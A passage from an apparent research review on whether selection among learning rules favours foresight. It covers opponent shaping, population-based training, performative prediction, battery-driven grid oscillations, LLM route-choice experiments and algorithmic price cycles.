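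Yet in every row with a naive learner, that learner would earn more by becoming a shaper. It would gain 4 as the first shaper in the group and 1 as the second or third. If types spread according to individual payoff, shapers would take over and the average would return to zero. Shapers that cooperated with one another would avoid part of this loss, but the example shows that selection can favour shaping well beyond the share that is best for the group.

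Souly and colleagues set the number of shapers in each group themselves, so they didn't test selection between the types. They also trained the shapers as teams, by keeping the parameters of the most successful sets of shapers, so a shaper's training depended on how well its teammates did.

The effect of adding shapers depends on how many cooperators a game needs. In a snowdrift game, where one player is enough to clear the road, more shapers raised the total payoff because they made it easier to settle which naive learner would do the work. In a stag hunt and a commons game that need several cooperators, adding shapers didn't help overall. A single shaper also helped less as groups grew from three players to five.

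### When learning rules do compete

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) put learning rules themselves under selection. Their learners play a repeated game with a fixed partner and regularly consider a small random change to their strategy. A selfish learner adopts the change if it raises its own payoff. The competing rule, fairness-mediated team learning, sometimes asks whether the change raises the pair's total payoff and sometimes whether it narrows the gap between the two players. It asks about the total with probability

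ω = exp(−(π₁ − π₂)² / 2σ²)

where π₁ and π₂ are the players' current payoffs and σ is the learner's tolerance of inequality. With σ = 0.1, as in their main example, ω is 1 when payoffs are equal, 0.61 when they differ by 0.1 and 0.01 when they differ by 0.3. The team learner therefore looks for joint gains until its partner gets ahead, and then concentrates on closing the gap.

In that example, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Two selfish learners reach mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs, and usually end in mutual defection. If one is a team learner, nearly all runs end in cooperation. Starting from mutual defection, the team learner tries some cooperation, which lowers its own payoff. It then learns to cooperate mainly when its partner does, so the selfish partner earns more by cooperating too.

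McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules spread by replicator dynamics, using the payoffs that each pairing had reached after a given number of learning steps:

| Learning steps before payoffs count | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning takes over |
| About 20 to 60 | Whichever rule starts out common enough takes over |
| More than about 60 | Team learning takes over |

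If agents learn for enough steps before selection acts, team learners spread from a starting share of 0.001, even though a team learner never earns more than its selfish partner in any of the games studied. They spread because both members of a mixed pair end up earning close to 1, while most selfish pairs earn close to 0, and nearly all selfish learners are paired with each other as long as team learners are rare. If selection acts after only a few steps, payoffs reflect the team learner's early sacrifices but not the cooperation that follows.

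Team learning can't invade when selfish learners already do as well as possible. In the hero game, both players gain when they choose different actions, but each prefers to take the more rewarding one. Selfish pairs find an outcome with the highest possible total payoff, though they may split it unfairly. Replicator dynamics depends only on a rule's average payoff, so making the split fairer gives team learners no advantage.

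In this study, team learners without foresight invade a population of myopic learners. A team learner judges each change to its own strategy by what both players would earn if the partner's strategy stayed the same. Its changes still influence what the partner learns, and because the pair stays together, the team learner receives part of the gain. The study doesn't test whether the invaders calm cycles, because its selfish learners typically settle on a bad outcome instead of cycling.

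### Recent studies of selection among learning rules

An agent can even steer its partner by learning badly. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let selection act on payoff sensitivity, or how strongly a learner responds to payoff differences. In their snowdrift game, mutual cooperation earns 1, mutual defection earns 0, and a lone defector gets 1.5 while its partner gets 0.1. If we pair a learner of sensitivity 2 with one of sensitivity 16 in their model, the less sensitive learner earns 0.74 on average and the other earns 0.63.

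The less sensitive learner gains because it often switches to defection when it is the lone cooperator. It does so in 45% of the cases in which it reconsiders, although this lowers its payoff from 0.1 to 0. The more sensitive learner then usually switches to cooperation. When sensitivity evolves in this game, it stops rising at about 5.6. In most prisoner's dilemmas, it rises without limit, which lowers everyone's payoff. In one stag hunt, the population splits into a group of sensitive learners and a group that chooses almost at random.

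Couto and colleagues test invasion only among myopic rules. Their results matter for foresight because shapers also often respond more slowly than their partners. A shaper that beats an ordinary naive learner may owe some of its success to responding slowly, and comparing it with an equally slow myopic learner would show how much. Payoff sensitivity plays the same role as the intensity of choice in the cobweb market. Selection might keep that intensity low enough to prevent chaos in the market, but Couto and colleagues didn't study a game with cycles like the market's.

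*Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026), a more open-ended simulation, found no generally superior way of learning. Ge and Cheng trained cells with their own neural networks on a shared grid, under three combinations of evolution and reinforcement learning, then froze the networks and let them compete for space. The combinations that included reinforcement learning had scored higher in training, but the winners of the contests varied with the training run and the setting. The contests compared the products of learning rules and did not test foresight or the damping of cycles.

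Reinforcement learners also differ in how much they value future rewards, and selection could act on this difference. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of learners whose environment stays productive only if both cooperate. Cooperation costs c and gives the partner b_A in the productive state or b_B in the degraded one. Learners can sustain cooperation in both states if their discount factor, the weight they give to the next round relative to this one, exceeds c/(b_A − b_B).

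All the learners in the model have the same discount factor, so the results don't show whether a higher one would spread, but the payoffs suggest it could. With c = 1, b_A = 3 and b_B = 1.5, two learners with a discount factor above 0.67 can earn 2 a round. A learner that ignores the future always defects, which keeps the environment degraded, so a far-sighted partner does best to defect too and both earn zero. Two short-sighted learners also earn zero, so far-sighted learners lose nothing against short-sighted ones and gain when they meet each other. They could spread from any initial share, though very slowly at first, provided that they learn separately with each partner and that looking ahead doesn't reduce their payoff.

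Geng and colleagues also found a cycle that hardly needs damping, because cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout. Agents that learned to choose among whole strategies for a repeated game ended up rotating between a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and the reverse of tit-for-tat.

The closest recent work to selection for learning awareness is *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, by Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026). They trained a neural network to serve as a learning rule, called DUOS. After each 20-round match, DUOS updates its agent's policy based on the agent's actions and payoffs and the opponent's actions. They trained it to maximise the agent's payoff over a long series of matches, without an explicit objective to shape opponents.

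In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DUOS learned to shape its opponents' learning. By the end of a series, naive opponents cooperated in 93% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16%. When Lee and colleagues replayed each series with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, the naive learners cooperated in 14% of rounds, so the changes in DUOS's policy had taught them to cooperate.

DUOS earned 3.96 a round against a naive learner, which earned 0.90, and 2.93 against a copy of itself. Two naive learners earn about 1 each. A rare DUOS agent would therefore invade a naive population, and a naive learner couldn't invade a DUOS population. M-FOS earned 3.91 against naive learners in Chicken, but two M-FOS agents scored close to the worst of any pair tested. M-FOS would therefore spread only while rare, like LOLA in the earlier calculation for Chicken.

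Lee and colleagues ran a tournament, though, with no population whose shares could change, so their payoffs are only indirect evidence about invasion and no evidence about damping. The training also differed from selection among individuals. DUOS met copies of itself in 40% of its initial training, and in those matches the researchers credited each copy with the average of the two payoffs, so neither gained by exploiting the other. In a population where each agent keeps only what it earns, a rule that exploited its own copies might have done better.

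## Does population-based training select for foresight?

Jaderberg and colleagues introduced population-based training in 2017. It trains many models in parallel and copies the better ones over the worse. The shares of different kinds of learner can change during training, unlike in the DUOS tournament, so in principle we could watch foresight spread or die out. No study appears to have introduced forecasters into a myopic training population and tracked their share. The evidence comes instead from runs in which a setting related to foresight evolved, and from experiments that show which learners the method copies.

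### Train, compare, copy, vary

A learner in such a population has weights, the numbers inside its neural network that training adjusts, and hyperparameters, the settings that control how it trains, such as its learning rate. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, describe a standard procedure that repeats four steps:

1. Every learner trains for a fixed number of steps, the copying interval.
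2. The program tests all the learners and ranks them by score.
3. Each learner in the bottom quarter takes over the weights and hyperparameters of one in the top quarter.
4. The new copies vary their hyperparameters slightly, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.25.

The hyperparameter most closely tied to foresight is the discount factor γ. A learner looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens its horizon from 10 steps to 100. A longer horizon doesn't account for changes in other agents' behaviour. A program that searches through future moves also has a planning depth, which is how many moves ahead it searches. Other kinds of foresight are learned and stored in the weights, such as a model that predicts what the environment will do next or one that predicts other agents' behaviour. Learners can inherit all of these, but only the discount factor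 evolved in the runs described below.

Population-based training copies weights and hyperparameters together, so a hyperparameter can spread without being useful. Doulazmi and colleagues ran a version in which learners copied weights but never changed their hyperparameters. Scores on one simulated robot still improved, because copying spreads the weights from lucky runs.

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect when they started eight language models with poor hyperparameters and trained them on logic puzzles. Models that trained independently ended at 41% accuracy. Copying alone raised this to 70%, and copying with variation raised it to 76%. So if a population's average discount factor rises, it may simply be because the best learner happened to have a high one and was copied.

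### How training matches the evolutionary models

The parts of population-based training correspond fairly closely to the parts of the game with L and H:

| In the game with L and H | In population-based training |
|---|---|
| Type | Hyperparameters, and any predictor in the weights |
| Strategy | The behaviour that the weights produce |
| Type-switching speed s | How often learners copy (a shorter interval means faster switching) |
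| Forecasting cost C | Extra computation, if the comparison counts it |
| Payoffs on which types compete | Scores within the evaluation window |

A learner that copies another takes on both its strategy and its type, just as an agent did when a forecaster met a myopic agent. But here every learner trains by its own rule, however rare that rule is. A lone forecaster could therefore use its forecasts from the start, so the reason forecasters needed a critical mass in the well-mixed model no longer applies.

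Whether the extra computation for forecasting puts a learner at a disadvantage depends on how the program compares learners. Suppose a learner that plans ahead needs four times as much computation per step as a myopic one. Some versions of the method compare learners after equal numbers of steps, so the planner's extra computation doesn't count against it. Xu and colleagues compare them after equal amounts of computation, when the planner would have completed only a quarter as many steps.

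Unlike C in the model, which was constant, this penalty changes during training. The planner loses the progress it could have made in the missing steps, which is a lot while scores are climbing and little once they level off. We therefore expect methods that take more computation to survive selection more easily late in training. Xu and colleagues saw something like this in one of the puzzle runs. The population at first favoured noisy updates that took little computation. Later it made more attempts at each puzzle, which takes more computation but gives a more accurate estimate of how to improve. None of the changes they report concerns how far ahead a model looks.

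The evaluation window matters most when payoffs cycle. With the sine-wave payoffs used earlier, the anticipatory learner earns more than the myopic one over a full cycle, but it would rank lower in a quarter of comparisons made at random moments. To select for its average advantage, the program would have to measure payoffs over at least one full cycle.

### A short-sighted selection step

The copying step uses only the scores learners have reached so far, however far ahead the learners themselves look. Doulazmi and colleagues call this greediness. For example, lowering the learning rate often improves a learner's score at once, because the learner stops exploring and refines what it already does. The others then copy the low rate, and the population loses its ability to find anything better. Repeated copying also makes the learners more alike, which leaves the population with fewer alternatives.

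To measure the damage, Doulazmi and colleagues trained populations of 32 learners to control five simulated robots. They compared standard population-based training, in which learners copied one another every million steps, with random search, in which learners started with random hyperparameters and never copied. Each learner trained alone, so these results concern selection, not feedback between agents.

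| Robot | Random search, 50 million steps | Standard method, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | Standard method, 1 billion | Multiple frequencies, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
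| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

After a billion steps, random search had beaten the standard method on four of the five robots. On Walker2D, the standard method was ahead at 50 million steps but then hardly improved, while random search's score more than doubled.

The last column shows Doulazmi and colleagues' remedy. They split the population into four groups of eight learners, which copy every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. When a learner in a slow group copies a better one from a faster group, it takes only the weights, so hyperparameters that improve scores quickly can't take over the slow groups. When a learner in a fast group copies from a slower one, it takes the weights and the hyperparameters. This version scored highest on all five robots. When the whole population used a single interval, the best interval depended on the robot. For example, it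 was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah.

The hyperparameters that evolved in these runs were the learning rate and an exploration bonus. Long horizons could suffer in the same way, because near-term rewards are easier to estimate than distant ones. A far-sighted learner may improve slowly at first and disappear from the population before its longer horizon becomes an advantage.

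### When selection can see long-run results

Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, analyse the opposite case, in which training is so much faster than copying that the weights settle before each comparison. Let ρ(h) be the share of learners with hyperparameters h. If mutations are small and selection is weak, the shares follow

∂ρ/∂t = ρ(h) [F(h) − F̄] + (σ²/2) Δρ

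The first term on the right is replicator dynamics, with F(h) in place of a strategy's payoff and F̄ as the population average. The second term spreads the population through mutations of size σ. The effective fitness F(h) is the average score of the weights that training with h tends to produce. In this limit, selection depends on the results a horizon eventually leads to, so a slow start does no harm. Borghi and colleagues prove that the population's average setting moves towards the best one if there is a single best setting, selection is strong enough and some technical conditions hold.

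Effective fitness is the logarithm of the average of exp(score), which gives extra weight to high scores, so settings with erratic results can spread even if they do no better on average. For example, a setting that is equally likely to produce a score of 0 or 2 has an effective fitness of 1.43, while one that always produces a score of 1 has an effective fitness of 1. Averaging each learner's own score over time before comparing learners reduces the role of luck. When Borghi and colleagues trained 500 networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, averaging over more episodes made the comparisons steadier and sped up learning.

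We can't use this theory to determine whether foresight damps cycles, because in it each learner's score depends only on its own weights and hyperparameters. Without mutation, the population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness, so it never falls and the population shares can't cycle. For learners that share an environment, F(h) would also have to depend on what the other learners do.

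### Far-sighted behaviour without foresight

Copying can favour behaviour that increases later reward even if no learner looks ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with learners whose discount factor was zero. Each learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowered its reward by 0.5 at the current step and raised it by 1 at the next. A learner that always cooperated earned 0 per step and one that always defected earned −0.5, although defecting always gave the higher immediate reward.

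Without copying, the learners defected, as expected. With population-based training they often cooperated, especially in large populations with short copying intervals. By chance some learners cooperated more than others, earned more and so left more copies. This happened even when learners copied after every step, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago and tends to be receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when earnings are compared.

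These learners couldn't predict anything. Each had a single adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. So if a trained population behaves as though it cares about the future, we can't conclude that agents with foresight have taken over.

Krueger and colleagues then moved the learners between copies of the environment after every step, so the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner arrived next. Cooperation fell to nearly its level without copying, but remained as high as 20% in some small populations with very short intervals.

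The payoffs explain the fall. Suppose that a share c of the learners cooperate and each learner arrives in an environment that a random other learner has just left. Cooperators then earn c − 1 on average and defectors earn c − 0.5, so defectors always earn 0.5 more. Defectors should also earn more when many learners share one environment. A learner that improves its surroundings is copied more only if the improvement benefits it or its copies more than their rivals. Forecasters in the L and H game could spread because switching strategies at better times also gave them a private gain.

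Population-based training made the environment change more in a simulated news service. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders to predict which type of article a user would click on. Recommenders in a population that copied every ten steps became accurate sooner than those trained without copying, but they also shifted users' interests faster and further. Moving the recommenders around didn't solve the problem in this experiment.

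### Which horizons evolve when learners play each other?

The best-known early run with a shared environment taught agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), a survey, explains that agents had Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from match results. An agent that lost often enough to another, for example 70% of the time, copied the winner's policy, its hyperparameters and the weights it gave to different game events. It then varied the copied values by up to about 20%, each with a probability of 5%. The survey mentions that learning rates and reward weights evolved, but does not mention a discount factor.

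In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) let discount factors evolve while training 32 agents to play two-a-side football in a physics simulation. They drew four agents at random for each match. An agent became a copy of another if its Elo rating implied less than a 47% chance of beating that agent, which takes a gap of only about 21 points. Agents had to train for a long time between copies to keep the population varied.

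The discount factor rose over training, so the population came to look further ahead. In another run, each kind of reward had its own discount factor. Horizons grew longer for scoring goals, conceding them and moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. The horizon for running towards the ball, which was also rewarded, became shorter once agents had learned to move. The agents all chased the ball at first, but later began to spread out and make long passes.

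This is the closest evidence that population-based training selects for longer horizons among agents that affect one another, but it is weak. Liu and colleagues repeated a run three times and singled out two hyperparameters that evolved consistently, but the discount factor wasn't one of them. It could also have risen because agents with higher discount factors happened to have better weights. Even if selection did favor a higher discount factor, feedback between agents may not have been the reason, because any learner can make better use of a long horizon once it has learned to estimate distant rewards. Separating these explanations would require training the same population with each agent alone or against fixed opponents.

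The football agents also started with discount factors that gave some weight to the future, so the experiment didn't show far-sighted agents invading a myopic population. It didn't test whether longer horizons reduced any oscillation either.

### Cycles between strategies, and the league's remedy

Training populations can cycle because, as in rock-paper-scissors, strategies can beat one another in a loop. Among football teams from earlier training runs, Liu and colleagues found that team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Elo ratings can't show this pattern because they reduce each team to one number. B had the highest rating of ten teams and A the fifth highest, although A avoided defeat in most of its matches against B.

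A population that copies whoever is winning can go round such a loop, from C to B to A and back to C, even though each copying step succeeds against current opponents.

League training, which DeepMind used for its StarCraft program AlphaStar in 2019, is meant to prevent this by keeping old opponents. LeRoy and Kolb (2025) write in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* that the aim is often a single policy that can defeat or match every earlier version. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) used the method late in training. A main agent trained continuously, mostly against opponents it couldn't yet beat, while other agents trained alongside it to exploit its weaknesses.

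Rock-paper-scissors shows why old opponents help. Suppose an agent plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each, while most of the current population plays rock. Training against that population would push the agent further towards paper. But if the league has kept some players that always choose scissors, the agent loses to them by 0.25 a round on average. The league therefore gives it more matches against them, which push it back towards rock. If the league keeps players that always choose rock, others that always choose paper and others that always choose scissors, the only policy that none of them beats on average is to play each move a third of the time.

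The league damps cycles by keeping an archive of old opponents, without requiring any agent to predict which strategy will become common next. Researchers choose to keep those opponents, so the damping doesn't depend on selection favouring agents with long memories. The archive must also contain the right opponents. Outside zero-sum games, a learner that responds to past behaviour can still cycle, as fictitious play does in the Shapley game.

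### When oscillation accompanies progress

Damping the oscillations may not always be a good idea. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) trained a population of four teachers and four students, all built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The teachers wrote programming problems and the students tried to solve them. A teacher's reward was the share of its student's attempts that failed, or zero if they all failed, so teachers did best with problems that were hard but solvable. Every ten steps, the training process replaced the weakest teacher and the weakest student with altered copies or combinations of stronger ones.

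The students' success rate went up and down throughout training. As teachers found harder problems, students failed more often, and when the students caught up, the teachers made the problems harder again. For comparison, a single model that wrote its own problems soon solved nearly all of them, but it had learned to write easy ones, some as trivial as multiplying a number by 3.

On tests it hadn't trained on, the population did better than the single model. Its members averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, compared with 17.3% for the single model. On seven mathematics tests, the averages were 38.2% for the population and 34.1% for the single model. Each member received as much training as the single model, so the population as a whole received about eight times as much.

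These results show that oscillation can accompany progress, but not that it causes progress. One teacher and one student beat the single model on most tests, although their success rates oscillated less than with eight of each. Using eight of each improved scores on some tests but not others. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from separating the teacher and student roles.

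This cycle also differs from the one in the fishery, where the numbers of boats and fish return to where they began. Here the success rate kept returning to earlier levels while the problems became more complex. Teachers with foresight might steady the success rate by anticipating their students' progress and raising the difficulty smoothly. But if teachers and students with foresight instead settled on problems that the students could already solve, the success rate would stop oscillating and the students would stop learning much.

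## What do deployed systems that share an environment show?

Software already buys and sells power for batteries, picks routes for drivers and sets prices for online sellers. Each of these systems reacts to conditions that it and similar systems help create, so we can check whether the cycles in the models occur in practice. Field data exist for electricity grids and online retail, while the evidence on routing and shared fisheries comes from simulations and laboratory experiments. No study of these settings appears to have tracked the share of forecasters over time, so the evidence on selection is indirect.

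### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a navigation service predicts each morning how many cars a minute will cross a bridge, and drivers who see a high forecast go another way. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, because publishing the forecast changes the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020. A one-line version is

y = a − b·f

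where f is the forecast, y is the actual traffic and b is how strongly drivers respond. Suppose the service retrains daily, using yesterday's traffic as today's forecast. The forecast is correct only at a/(1 + b), and each retraining multiplies its distance from that value by −b. In both of these examples the correct forecast is 60:

| Day | Forecast, weak response (a = 90, b = 0.5) | Forecast, strong response (a = 132, b = 1.2) |
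|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 65 | 72 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 45.6 |
| 4 | 61.3 | 77.3 |
| 5 | 59.4 | 39.3 |

The forecasts behave like prices in the cobweb market. They settle if b is below 1 and swing more and more widely if b is above 1.

*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a general condition for a single model, whose retraining converges if ε < α/β. Here ε is how far the data shift when the model changes, α is how sharply the model's loss curves around its minimum, and β is how strongly the slope of the loss responds to changes in the model and the data. For squared errors, α and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, as for the bridge.

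Several predictors can be unstable together even if each would be stable alone. Suppose two services forecast the same traffic, and y = 144 − 0.7f₁ − 0.7f₂, where y is the traffic and f₁ and f₂ are the forecasts. If one forecast stayed fixed, the other would settle as its service retrained, but when both services retrain each round, their errors grow by 40% a round.

In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) use a matrix of how far each predictor's best model can move when another predictor's model changes. They prove that retraining converges, for any number of predictors, if the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which the network eventually multiplies a disturbance, is below 1. For the two services it is 1.4. The pattern of influence also matters. If nine predictors form a ring and each affects only the next, with a strength of 0.5, the spectral radius is 0.5 and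 they converge. An older criterion that combines all the effects into one number gives 1.5 for the same ring, so it does not guarantee convergence.

Mahrous and Di Pietro construct noisy systems with a radius above 1 in which the losses of any learner that sees only local information grow in proportion to time, for up to about 1/(radius − 1) rounds. Other systems with a radius above 1 may still settle.

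A service that models its own effect can avoid the swings. In the strong-response example, raising the forecast from 50 to 72 lowered traffic from 72 to 45.6, so b is 1.2. The service can use this to calculate that a forecast of 60 will match the traffic it produces, and publish it on the third day. Even a poor estimate of b helps. If the service believes that b is 0.6, half its true value, each error is 38% as large as the one before. But the resulting forecasts are the same as if the service moved each forecast only 62.5% of the way towards the latest outcome, so a service that updated this cautiously would do equally well without modelling its own effect.

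With two services, one can steady both by modeling its own effect. If it assumes that its rival's forecast will stay the same, and the rival keeps retraining as before, the swings shrink by about 1% a round instead of growing by 40%. If both model their own effects, the swings shrink by 59% a round. When only one does, its forecast errors are about 29% smaller than its rival's, which would give users some reason to switch to it, though this advantage disappears along with the swings.

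Some stability theorems allow the swings to continue. Mahrous and Di Pietro describe a 2026 result by Farina and Perdomo in which no-regret learners reach approximate stability under much weaker assumptions. That stability applies to a mixture of all the models deployed so far, so the latest model may keep changing.

### Batteries that react to the same signal

Supply and demand on an electricity grid have to match at every moment. The Dutch grid operator, TenneT, publishes the grid's surplus or shortage with a short delay, and firms can earn money by departing from their planned output or consumption to reduce it. This is called passive balancing.

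The clearest measured oscillation comes from Netbeheer Nederland's *codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*, a proposal that the Dutch grid operators sent to their regulator in March 2025 to limit how fast firms may react. On one morning, the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1 GW between 8 and 10 o'clock. Four large sites were measured switching on and off in the same period, so the weather probably wasn't the cause.

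The proposal also compares each minute's imbalance with the quarter-hour average. The typical gap grew from about 40 MW in November and December 2023 to 60 MW in July and August 2024. Some of that increase could be seasonal, since there is more solar power in summer than in winter.

*aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators* links the oscillations to many batteries using the same strategy at once, and names Zonneplan, which manages home batteries, as an example of a business built on that strategy. But neither source separates firms that forecast the imbalance from firms that only react to it, and industry associations complained that nobody knew exactly which firms were causing the oscillations.

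In December 2024 TenneT lengthened the delay before publication to five minutes. In the models, older information makes cycles worse if agents react as strongly as before, but TenneT expected the delay to reduce reactions. By February 2025 it reported a slight improvement, though the swings were still too large to manage well. TenneT had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

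The associations asked whether real-time publication would let firms stop before they overshot. TenneT agreed that it would in principle, but feared that some firms would then push the imbalance the other way to profit from it. It preferred to cap how fast units change their output at 20% of capacity a minute, or 100 MW a minute for units above 500 MW. The associations replied that growing capacity would bring the swings back. At 20% a minute, 5 GW of smaller batteries could still move the balance by 1 GW in a minute.

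In *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026) used 2023 Belgian market data to simulate how the effect depends on the size of the battery fleet. Each battery charged at full power when the latest published price was low enough, discharged when it was high enough, and otherwise did nothing. None predicted prices or accounted for its own effect on them.

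The same swings appear with rounder numbers. If the grid has a surplus of 150 MW and 100 MW of batteries start charging, the surplus falls to 50 MW. If 400 MW start charging, the surplus becomes a shortage of 250 MW. The price then rises, the 400 MW of batteries discharge, and the surplus reaches 550 MW.

In the simulation, adding 200 MW of batteries lowered the cost of balancing the grid by about 12.5%. Beyond that the saving shrank, and from 450 MW the cost was higher than with no added batteries. Profit per unit of capacity fell as the fleet grew, steeply at first, but batteries still made money after the total balancing cost started to rise. Investors would therefore still have an incentive to add batteries that only react, even though these were making the grid less stable. Part of the reason may be that payments depend on quarter-hour averages, in which minute-to-minute swings largely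 cancel out.

Bruninx and colleagues suggest encouraging battery owners to account for their own market impact and for the reactions of others. For small owners, accounting for others' reactions matters much more. The owner of 10 MW in a 400 MW fleet has little effect on the price, so modelling that effect wouldn't stop the overshoot. The owner would have to predict how the owners of the other 390 MW will act.

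German evidence suggests that reactions to imbalance data can also help. *Speculative Imbalance Positions by Non-Physical Traders* (2026) describes a 2020 study by Koch and Maskos, who found that firms changed their trades after the latest system balance came out. These changes reduced the volume of balancing operators had to do and the 95th percentile of imbalances. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026) gives Germany as an example of a market where firms use advanced forecasting because final imbalance prices appear only after the event. But the German and Dutch markets also have different rules, and the German study is from 2020, so comparing them can't show whether firms that forecast calm the German grid while firms that react disturb the Dutch one.

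Tolstrup and colleagues write that without timely public data, passive balancing is limited to larger firms that forecast well. Publishing the data lets smaller firms take part and removes some of the forecasters' advantage. Belgium now plans to publish forecasts of the imbalance price, partly to avoid oscillations. If all the batteries respond to the same forecast, the forecast will need to account for their response, or it will fail in the same way as the bridge forecast.

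Forecasting well may also become less profitable as batteries spread. In *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* (2025), a Dutch study of local grids, CE Delft expects large batteries and other flexible devices to use up the limited imbalance quickly. At a meeting on the Dutch proposal, an association of business energy users said its members had recently been reacting less because the benefits didn't justify the effort.

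### Drivers who receive the same tip

Recent studies report that real-time route guidance can cause congestion or make traffic oscillate. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues, 2026) starts from these studies and derives a class of traffic information that keeps the flow stable. An experiment with language models lets us look more closely at what happens when some drivers anticipate others.

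Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A road took 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. The agents always knew their own recent travel times. Ezaki and colleagues ran each of these conditions ten times:

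| Extra information | Agents changing roads each round | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 66% | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | About 70% | 64 minutes |
| The tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 7% | 95 minutes |

Without extra information, nearly everyone moved to the other road each day, and the congestion moved with them. The warning stopped this oscillation, but trips were almost as slow as before, because about 96% of agents stayed on one road to avoid congestion on the other that never formed. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, a driver who switched alone would have cut a 95-minute trip to 26 minutes. Ending an oscillation therefore doesn't guarantee a better outcome, or even an equilibrium.

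Trips were shortest when only some agents were warned. In groups of 20, Ezaki and colleagues gave some agents the tip and warning and the rest only yesterday's travel times. Trips averaged 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty. About 70% of the agents who saw only travel times chose the road that had been less crowded, compared with 4% of warned agents. If these rates stay the same in mixed groups, traffic splits evenly between the roads when about 30% of agents are warned.

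If agents could copy whoever had the shorter trips, the same rates imply that the warned type would spread at first. With 10% warned, warned agents would average about 50 minutes and the others 64. With 60% warned, the averages would be 74 and 54. The warned type would therefore grow from a small share and stop near 30%, which is also about where trips are shortest. This remains a prediction, because Ezaki and colleagues fixed the shares themselves and the real mixtures were less evenly balanced than the calculation assumes.

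Models that reason more don't always avoid the problem. When Ezaki and colleagues let GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing, trips in warned populations averaged 70 to 75 minutes, compared with 92 without reasoning. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even when it received only the tip, and its trips averaged 92 minutes.

People did much better, with twelve groups of 20 averaging about 62 minutes whether they saw travel times or the tip with the warning. Some people consistently followed the information and others did the opposite, so traffic stayed nearly balanced between the two roads.

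People who shared the roads with warned agents benefited from the agents' mistake. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people took the emptier road 91% of the time and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. The people tended to change roads after slow trips and stay after fast ones, which a myopic learner can do without understanding the agents. In groups with only five agents, people and agents both averaged about 61 minutes.

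For comparison, Ezaki and colleagues also simulated simple myopic learners that favour the road with the lower estimated travel time. These learners split almost evenly between the roads when each had only its own experience, but oscillated when they all saw the same travel times. Sharing information can therefore start or calm a cycle among myopic learners.

### Prices that fall in steps and jump back

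Online sellers often use repricing software, which changes a price automatically when a competitor's price changes. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 for an item, and each seller's software keeps undercutting the other's price by $1. The price falls from $20 to $11 and stays there. If one seller then raises its price to $20, the other's software follows to $19, and the undercutting begins again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle.

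*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports price cycles in field data. Firms that started using repricing software cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. Software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a price in the hope that competitors will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, adopting one of these strategies eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%.

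Resetting works because rival software responds to current prices, so resetting resembles the shaping of naive learners. The software that resets prices doesn't have to predict anything, because its designers can anticipate rivals' reactions and program it to raise the price on a schedule. In the example, the designers' foresight creates the cycle, because two sellers who only undercut would stay at $11.

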